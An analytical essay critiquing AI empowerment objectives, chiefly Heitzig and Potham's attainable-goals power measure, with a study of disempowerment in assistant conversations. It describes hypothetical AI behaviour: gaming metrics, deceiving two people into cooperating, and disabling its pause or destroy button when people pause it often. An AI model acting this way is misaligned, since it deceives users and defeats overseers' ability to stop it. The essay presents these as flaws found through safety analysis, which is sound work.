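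The easiest way to earn that reward would be to write text that a language model can easily predict. Repeated lines, stock comments and unused functions would all score highly, since a passage that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. The assistant could also stop where the user's next words are hard to guess but unimportant, such as just after the opening quotation mark of a test message, because the formula would count her as having a great deal of influence there.

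A more basic problem arises even without gaming, because a choice can be predictable and still matter. Suppose a program has to specify whether to overwrite old files, and 95% of similar programs do. That choice has only 0.29 bits of entropy, so the assistant fills in "yes", and a user who wanted to keep her files has to notice and reject the suggestion. Ellis and colleagues can reply that she always has that option, which is reasonable for code on a screen. The reply works less well for an extension they propose, in which an agent takes predictable actions automatically, because rejecting the suggestion doesn't restore files the agent has already overwritten.

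The probabilities also come from a model of what programmers usually write, not from this user. The assistant would therefore take more decisions away from someone with unusual aims than from someone with ordinary ones.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) look for a different kind of loss. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They stress that this concerns outcomes rather than capacities. For example, suppose someone who cares about a forest asks an AI to draft her comment on a plan to clear it, and submits the draft although it fails to express her position. By this definition she is disempowered to some extent, even though she could have written a different comment.

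The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. A small language model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each type of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers saw only summaries of grouped conversations. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the ratings mainly measured the potential for distortion. For example, if an AI confirms a user's belief in a government plot against her, the potential for distortion is rated severe, whatever she does next.

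Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential was less common for values and actions, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user saying that a message she had sent "wasn't me". They found these signs in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs, 0.018% for actions, and none for values. They think these rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

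Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. It was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use.

The rates depend heavily on the classifier. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a moderate case rated severe still meets that standard. If the process wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, the false alarms alone would exceed the reported 0.076%. The comparison between topics is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

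In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. So people's approval is poor evidence that an assistant has empowered them. This limits how much we can infer from 14 people preferring an assistant in the Empower study, although it doesn't show that anything went wrong in that study, where the tasks were technical.

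### Losses that leave the channel unchanged

A measure based on mutual information would miss most of what Sharma and colleagues looked for. Suppose a woman can stay with her partner or leave, and the two choices reliably lead to different lives. She has 1 bit of empowerment. If an AI wrongly convinces her that her partner is plotting against her, she still has 1 bit, because she has the same two choices and they lead to the same places. The formula depends only on how often each action leads to each outcome, so her mistake about what the choices mean doesn't affect it.

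Effective empowerment does depend on her behaviour, but the AI can raise it just by making her unsure, as happened when an assistant covered the signs on two doors. If she was undecided and becomes certain that she must leave, it falls to zero, even if she became certain by learning something true.

Values that a user has borrowed from an assistant are even harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues describe assistants that label a user's relatives or partners as toxic and tell her what to do about them. She may agree because she shares that judgement or because she has stopped making her own. Her actions can have the same probabilities and results in both cases, and then no amount of data about actions and outcomes would distinguish them.

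For actions, a channel measure can detect part of the loss. In some of the conversations, users asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. If a user always sends whatever the AI writes, anyone who has seen the draft can predict what she will do, so her effective empowerment at that point is zero. It is also zero if she reads each draft carefully and always sends it because it says exactly what she means. Under ordinary empowerment, she counts as free to write something else in both cases. Sharma and colleagues count only the first case as disempowerment, and only if the messages don't fit her values.

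Their definition has the opposite weakness, because it takes a person's circumstances as given. They say that a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values, although his cell may leave him with close to 0 bits. An assistant that closed off most of a person's options but was completely honest about it could pass their test, even though any reasonable count of her options would fall sharply.

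## A replacement measure based on attainable goals

Empowerment does not depend on whether a person knows which action leads to which outcome. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes replacing it with a measure of how many goals she could attain, given how she is likely to behave. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a version of this measure from axioms, with some details changed.

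The measure is meant to be the whole objective of an AI system, called the robot. The robot has no other task and doesn't infer what anyone actually wants. It needs a model of how the world works, a list of goals people might have, and a model of how a person with each goal would behave.

### Adding up attainable goals

A goal is a set of states that would satisfy it, such as every state in which a person is at home. Her capability C for goal g in state s is

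C(g; s) = 1 if s satisfies g
C(g; s) = γ × E[ C(g; s′) ] if it doesn't

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over what might happen if she pursued g while the robot and everyone else behaved as the model predicts. If events end without satisfying g, C is 0. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so C is the probability that she attains g, reduced for delay in the same way as reachability.

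Her individual power adds up these capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g; s)^ζ, summed over every goal g on the list

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With ζ = 2, if the goals concern only the final outcome and delay is ignored, two goals that she can attain for certain give 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. Four goals that she can each attain half the time give 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. This second case arises if she chooses which of two coins to flip, and each coin decides between two different outcomes. Her individual power is then zero, although her empowerment is 1 bit because she controls which coin decides the outcome.

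The measure also gives different scores to the switch, the coin and the dead buttons compared earlier. The switch scores 1 bit and the dead buttons score 0. The coin scores −1 bit, because she can attain each of its two results only half the time. The 2026 paper rules out negative individual power by requiring every state to satisfy at least one listed goal, so her current state always adds 1 to the sum.

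Several tricks that work on empowerment fail on this measure. If someone swaps the signs on the four doors, a visitor who trusts them never reaches the room she wants, so her capability for each room falls to zero. An assistant that makes a person unsure which of two doors leads home lowers her score. The sum includes goals she doesn't currently have, so she isn't penalised for being predictable, and an assistant gains nothing by persuading her to want less. An option the robot would always block adds nothing, since C depends on what the robot will do.

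### Why reliable goals count for more

Heitzig and Potham derive the exponent ζ from an axiom about reliability. Individual power must rise if one goal becomes less attainable and another, which was already at least as attainable, becomes more attainable by the same amount. Together with axioms about independence and delay, this requires ζ to be above 1. With ζ = 2, for example, changing the probabilities of attaining two goals from 50% each to 60% and 40% raises the sum of their squares from 0.50 to 0.52. The logarithm comes from a further axiom, under which total power over two unconnected parts of the world is the sum of the power over each.

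The axioms leave some choices open. Heitzig and Potham call the simple discounting in C a pragmatic choice, and they choose ζ = 2 partly for symmetry. With this value, someone who can bring about any of k outcomes scores log₂ k, and someone who faces k equally likely outcomes with no influence over them scores −log₂ k.

The reliability axiom can also reward taking away a person's choice. Suppose she can get whichever of two outcomes she wants 70% of the time. With ζ = 2, her sum is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98. If the robot makes one outcome certain and the other impossible, the sum rises to 1, but she loses what little control she had, about 0.12 bits of empowerment. The robot can increase the sum by deciding for her whenever her success rate is below about 71%. This seems a serious flaw in a measure of freedom, although the measure might suit someone who cares mainly about knowing what will happen.

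### Combining people, moments and risks

Instead of simply adding up people's power, as the joint objective in Disempower-Grid did with empowerment, Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s)), summed over every person

The parameter ξ sets how much extra weight the formula gives to people with little power. At ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes one person's last bit, her term alone becomes 1, so no gain to the other person can make up for it.

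This protection weakens as the number of people grows. If three people have 1 bit each, the robot can take one person's bit and more than make up for it by raising the other two above 2 bits. In general, gains to k others who start with 1 bit each can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if k > 2^ξ − 1. Preventing this with a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

The formula also doesn't always share resources equally. It splits money evenly if twice the money gives twice the bits. But in one example from 2025, a person's bits grow with the square of her share, so the whole amount gives 1 bit and half of it gives a quarter of a bit. The robot then gives everything to one of the two people.

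Changing the number of people causes a different problem. Each person adds a positive term to the sum, so an extra person lowers P however much power she has. If the set of people could change, the robot would gain by preventing births or by no longer counting someone as a person. Heitzig and Potham keep the set fixed, so someone who dies still counts. They expect questions about population ethics and about who counts as human to arise in very large applications.

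Long-term power combines P over time and over possible futures:

L = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−η P(sₜ)) )^ρ ]

The robot's own discount γᵣ makes later steps count for less, η penalises uneven power over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. If η and ρ are both 1 and only one moment matters, an even chance of P being 0 or 2 bits counts as 0.68 bits, less than a guaranteed 1 bit.

Here too, the axioms leave room for judgement, since they allow formulas that favour risk and uneven power over time as well as neutral ones. Heitzig and Potham choose the cautious versions to get the behaviour they want from the robot.

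### How many options to offer

Empowerment rises with every distinguishable option on a menu. But real people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from, and individual power takes this into account. Heitzig and Potham model a person who picks the option she wants from a menu of k with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

A higher β means fewer mistakes. The table shows the results, in bits, for β = 2 and ζ = 2.

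| Options | Chance she gets the one she wants | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.64 |

The best menu size is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), which is roughly six here. Twenty options are hardly better than two, and a hundred are worse than no choice.

This is an improvement on empowerment, but the recommended menus are still very long for careful people. In their 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham suggest a β between 3 and 7, assuming that people typically err between 0.1% and 5% of the time. For those values, the recommended menus have between 19 and about 1,100 options. With menus that long, the person gets what she wants only about half the time, because with ζ = 2 the extra goals outweigh the extra mistakes. A designer who wanted her to succeed about 90% of the time would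 need a ζ of about 10.

The result also depends on how the robot divides up a decision. A panel of eight lamps has 256 settings. If the person has to choose a setting from a single list at β = 2, her individual power is about −2.3 bits. If she sets the lamps one at a time, each is a choice between two options, and the total is about 5.1 bits. Breaking a hard choice into easy steps helps people, so some of the increase is justified. But the limit on menu length doesn't stop a robot from adding any number of small, pointless choices.

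### Confirmation, commitments and the pause button

The human-behaviour model also gives the robot a reason to ask whether an order was a mistake. Suppose a person wants one of two tasks done and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. At γ = 0.99, her capability for either task is 0.89 if the robot acts on the first press. If the robot asks her to confirm once, it rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because it adds delay and she may fail to confirm a correct order. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity is calculated as if people always take the actions they choose.

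In this example, the robot carries out the confirmed order because it has bound itself to do so. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would eventually obey even without a binding promise, since the person couldn't otherwise attain her goal, but this is less clear. Obeying an irreversible order removes some of her options, so the robot can keep her measured power higher by waiting another step. The same reasoning applies at the next step, as long as the robot expects to obey later.

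The robot has a reason to bind itself if it can. In an example from 2025, it can do task A, do task B, or give the person two buttons. If she doesn't know what the buttons do, she gets the task she wants half the time, and the sum is 1/2, less than the 1 the robot would get by doing task A. If the robot promises that one button means A and the other means B, and she always presses the right one, the sum is 2. The 2026 paper proves a more general result for one perfectly rational person and a robot that can commit to any plan. Real commitments are likely to be less complete, because nobody could explain a complicated plan in full.

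To encourage such promises, the 2025 version assumes that people expect the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this for its incentives rather than its realism. But a behaviour model that is wrong on purpose will also give wrong values for what people can do.

The robot's attitude to its own off switch is more worrying. In the 2026 model, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. The person presses pause with probability p at each step and destroy with probability q. While the robot is running, its help gives her d extra bits. If she has many bits either way, enabling the pause button beats disabling both buttons roughly when

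p × γᵣ × d < 1

With γᵣ at 0.99, a robot that adds 10 bits will accept a pause button if she uses it on less than about one step in ten. In the paper's simulation, where she has 100 bits with the robot and 90 without, the threshold is one in eleven. If the robot adds 50 bits, the threshold drops to about one in fifty. The condition for keeping the destroy button is stricter. If the robot adds 10 bits and she pauses it on 5% of steps, then under the same approximation the robot leaves the destroy button working only if q is below about 0.1%.

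So the robot usually allows pausing, but is less likely to when people want to pause it often. A robot that overestimates how much it helps could disable the button when people most need it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it may break down, which would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it, so they would lose less when it is paused.

They are unsure whether it is undesirable for the robot to refuse to be paused, since it refuses only when doing so raises measured human power. This is a weak defence, because people may want to pause the robot precisely when they think its measurements are wrong.

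A similar calculation makes the robot withhold dangerous things. In the 2025 paper, the robot can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option. But if she has about 100 attainable goals without it and γᵣ is 0.99, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance of her taking it is below about one in a million per step.

### What counts as one goal

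The measure still needs a list of goals, and the score can change with the list even if nothing else does. Suppose each state is a separate goal, and a traveller who makes no mistakes can go by car or by train. She has 1 bit. If the designer starts recording whether the train is red or blue, one state becomes two:

- If she can choose the colour, her score rises to 1.58 bits, as her empowerment did.
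- If the colour is random, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, and her score falls to 0.58 bits.

Splitting the car state as well gives her 2 bits if she controls the colours and 0 bits if they are random. Recording a detail nobody cares about can therefore add or remove one bit, even though she can still go to the same places.

Adding the blue train doesn't change the score if the goals are "travel by road" and "travel by rail", because a train of either colour satisfies the second. If she makes mistakes at the rate given by β = 2, adding it lowers her score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.58 bits, because she is more likely to board a train when she wanted the car. So the measure can handle duplicates, but only after somebody has judged which differences people have reason to care about, as Sen's approach also requires.

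Lamps raise the same problem. If the list includes every combination of a room and a lamp pattern, the additivity axiom requires adding the panel's 8 bits to the doors' 2 bits. For someone who makes no mistakes, the total is 10 bits, the same as with empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham expect to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals. They acknowledge that it could be wrong or manipulated, because some goals are broader than others and some come in many more variations. The 2026 axioms require only that every state satisfies at least one goal, so goals can overlap. If the list includes being warm, being indoors and being somewhere quiet, a person locked in a warm, quiet room scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, despite having no choice. A robot could therefore raise this score by confining people in places that satisfy many goals at once.

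The 2025 version avoids this kind of overlap by having each possible course of events satisfy exactly one goal. An appendix to the 2026 paper suggests making every state its own goal, so nobody has to write a separate list. But Heitzig and Potham had rejected single-state goals in 2025 because such goals work poorly when someone adds detail to the world model, as the train example shows.

If goals are single states, a person can also score well just by being carried around. Suppose a conveyor belt takes her through seven more rooms and she can't get off. She is certain to reach each room, so at γ = 0.99 she scores about 2.9 bits. Yet she can't stay in any room or avoid the others, and her empowerment is zero, even though she will get to whichever room she wants. A robot that maximizes this measure would have a reason to move people through as many different states as possible.

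### Changing the behaviour model and people's beliefs

Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and goal lists, leading to "wishful thinking". They are especially concerned about the model of human behaviour. This model affects every capability in the sum, so an error there can do more damage than a wrong belief about a single door.

For example, they allow β to depend on the situation, which gives the robot a reason to put people in situations where they make fewer mistakes. With six options, raising β from 2 to 3 increases a person's chance of getting the one she wants from 60% to 80%, and her individual power from 1.09 to 1.94 bits. If the robot did this by giving her a quiet room and clear labels, she would be better able to get what she wants. If it only gave her easy questions while it was estimating β, the estimate could rise by the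 same amount without her getting any better at hard choices.

The robot also affects the behaviour it predicts. Someone who always accepts its suggestions will look very predictable, and a learned model could treat that as competence. An observer can't tell whether she made a mistake without knowing what she wanted, which the robot is designed not to estimate. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the robot's predictions can change what they predict, but leave this problem to later work.

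A robot with an accurate model may still deceive people. In an example from the 2025 supplement, two people each have one goal and choose whether to cooperate. The table shows each person's chances of attaining their goal.

| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Neither cooperates | 1/6 | 1/6 |

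If each person has correct beliefs about the other, one cooperates and the other doesn't. Cooperating is the best response to someone who won't, so the robot can get both to cooperate by convincing each that the other won't. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises P from −3.3 to −1.8 bits.

The lie does raise the worse-off person's chance from 1/3 to 3/4, but it lowers the other person's from 1 to 3/4 and leaves both believing something false. Heitzig and Potham think the better total might justify the manipulation. They also suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts. This would discourage the lie, but only if the robot can measure the beliefs involved.

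The robot can also become powerful, because the formula adds up only human power. Heitzig and Potham imagine it opening a series of boxes of switches, where people can read the labels on fewer than half the switches. The robot hands over the switches with readable labels and moves on, because handing over the others would take time and wouldn't help anyone. If each box has ten switches and four have readable labels, after ten boxes people control 40 switches and the robot controls 60. It has no reason to use its switches unless it has to flip some to reach the next box. People's measured power rises at every step, so the score doesn't show how much control the robot has gained.

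### Choosing good actions only most of the time

Heitzig and Potham's main safeguard is soft maximisation. Instead of always taking the action with the highest score, the robot chooses each action with probability proportional to

2^(βᵣ × Q)

Q is the long-term power the robot expects after an action, in bits. At βᵣ = 5, the value used in the experiment, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose an action that scores 1 bit higher. Choosing actions by probability is meant to limit the harm from errors in the formula, which will almost certainly miss something important about power. A robot that always maximised the formula could drive whatever is missing to an extreme.

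Soft maximisation helps when the errors are small. If two actions differ by a tenth of a bit, the higher-scoring one is only about 1.4 times as likely to be chosen, so a small mistake in the measure has a limited effect. But an action that scores 8 bits higher, as using the lamp panel might, is about a trillion times as likely to be chosen. Soft maximisation therefore helps least with the measure's largest errors, which are the ones agents tend to exploit when they game it.

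It also makes the robot take actions that it correctly expects to be harmful. Suppose it can do nothing or press a switch that would reduce long-term power by 1 bit. At βᵣ = 5, it presses the switch on about one step in 33, so it will more likely than not press it within 23 steps. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a switch that destroys the world, which such a robot would press with some small probability. They suggest that the robot could plan as though it were prone to errors, which would keep it away from dangerous switches, but choose its actual actions more strictly.

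The 2026 paper also mentions using the measure as a limit. A robot could help a person with her actual goals as long as it expected long-term human power not to fall. It would then have no reason to add options indefinitely, though it could still lock doors and add lamps to compensate.

### One locked door

The experiment in the 2025 paper used a small grid with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door blocked her way, and only the robot could fetch the key and open it. Every open cell was a possible goal, and the robot didn't know which one she wanted to reach. The robot used ζ = 2 and ξ = 1. It learned by trial and error, first how she would behave with each goal and then what it should do.

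In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. The last step is encouraging, because a robot standing in the doorway would have blocked her even with the door open.

However, the experiment gives little evidence about whether this measure is better than the ones it would replace. Opening the door lets the person reach more cells, so a simple count of reachable cells would also reward it. The helper trained by Franzmeyer and colleagues also learned to open a door, by maximising the leader's choice. Heitzig and Potham didn't run another method on their grid for comparison. The grid had only one person, so it didn't test the fairness formula, and the list of goals included only locations. The robot also had no way to add lamps, change beliefs or disable a pause button, so the experiment couldn't test those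 ways of gaming a measure.

The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves larger experiments to a follow-up. Its results on menus, confirmation, commitments and pausing come from worked examples with one person each, and its claims about social norms and deception have no formal proof. Heitzig and Potham say the approach most needs thorough, independent red-teaming, in which other people deliberately try to make it fail, but neither paper reports any such testing.
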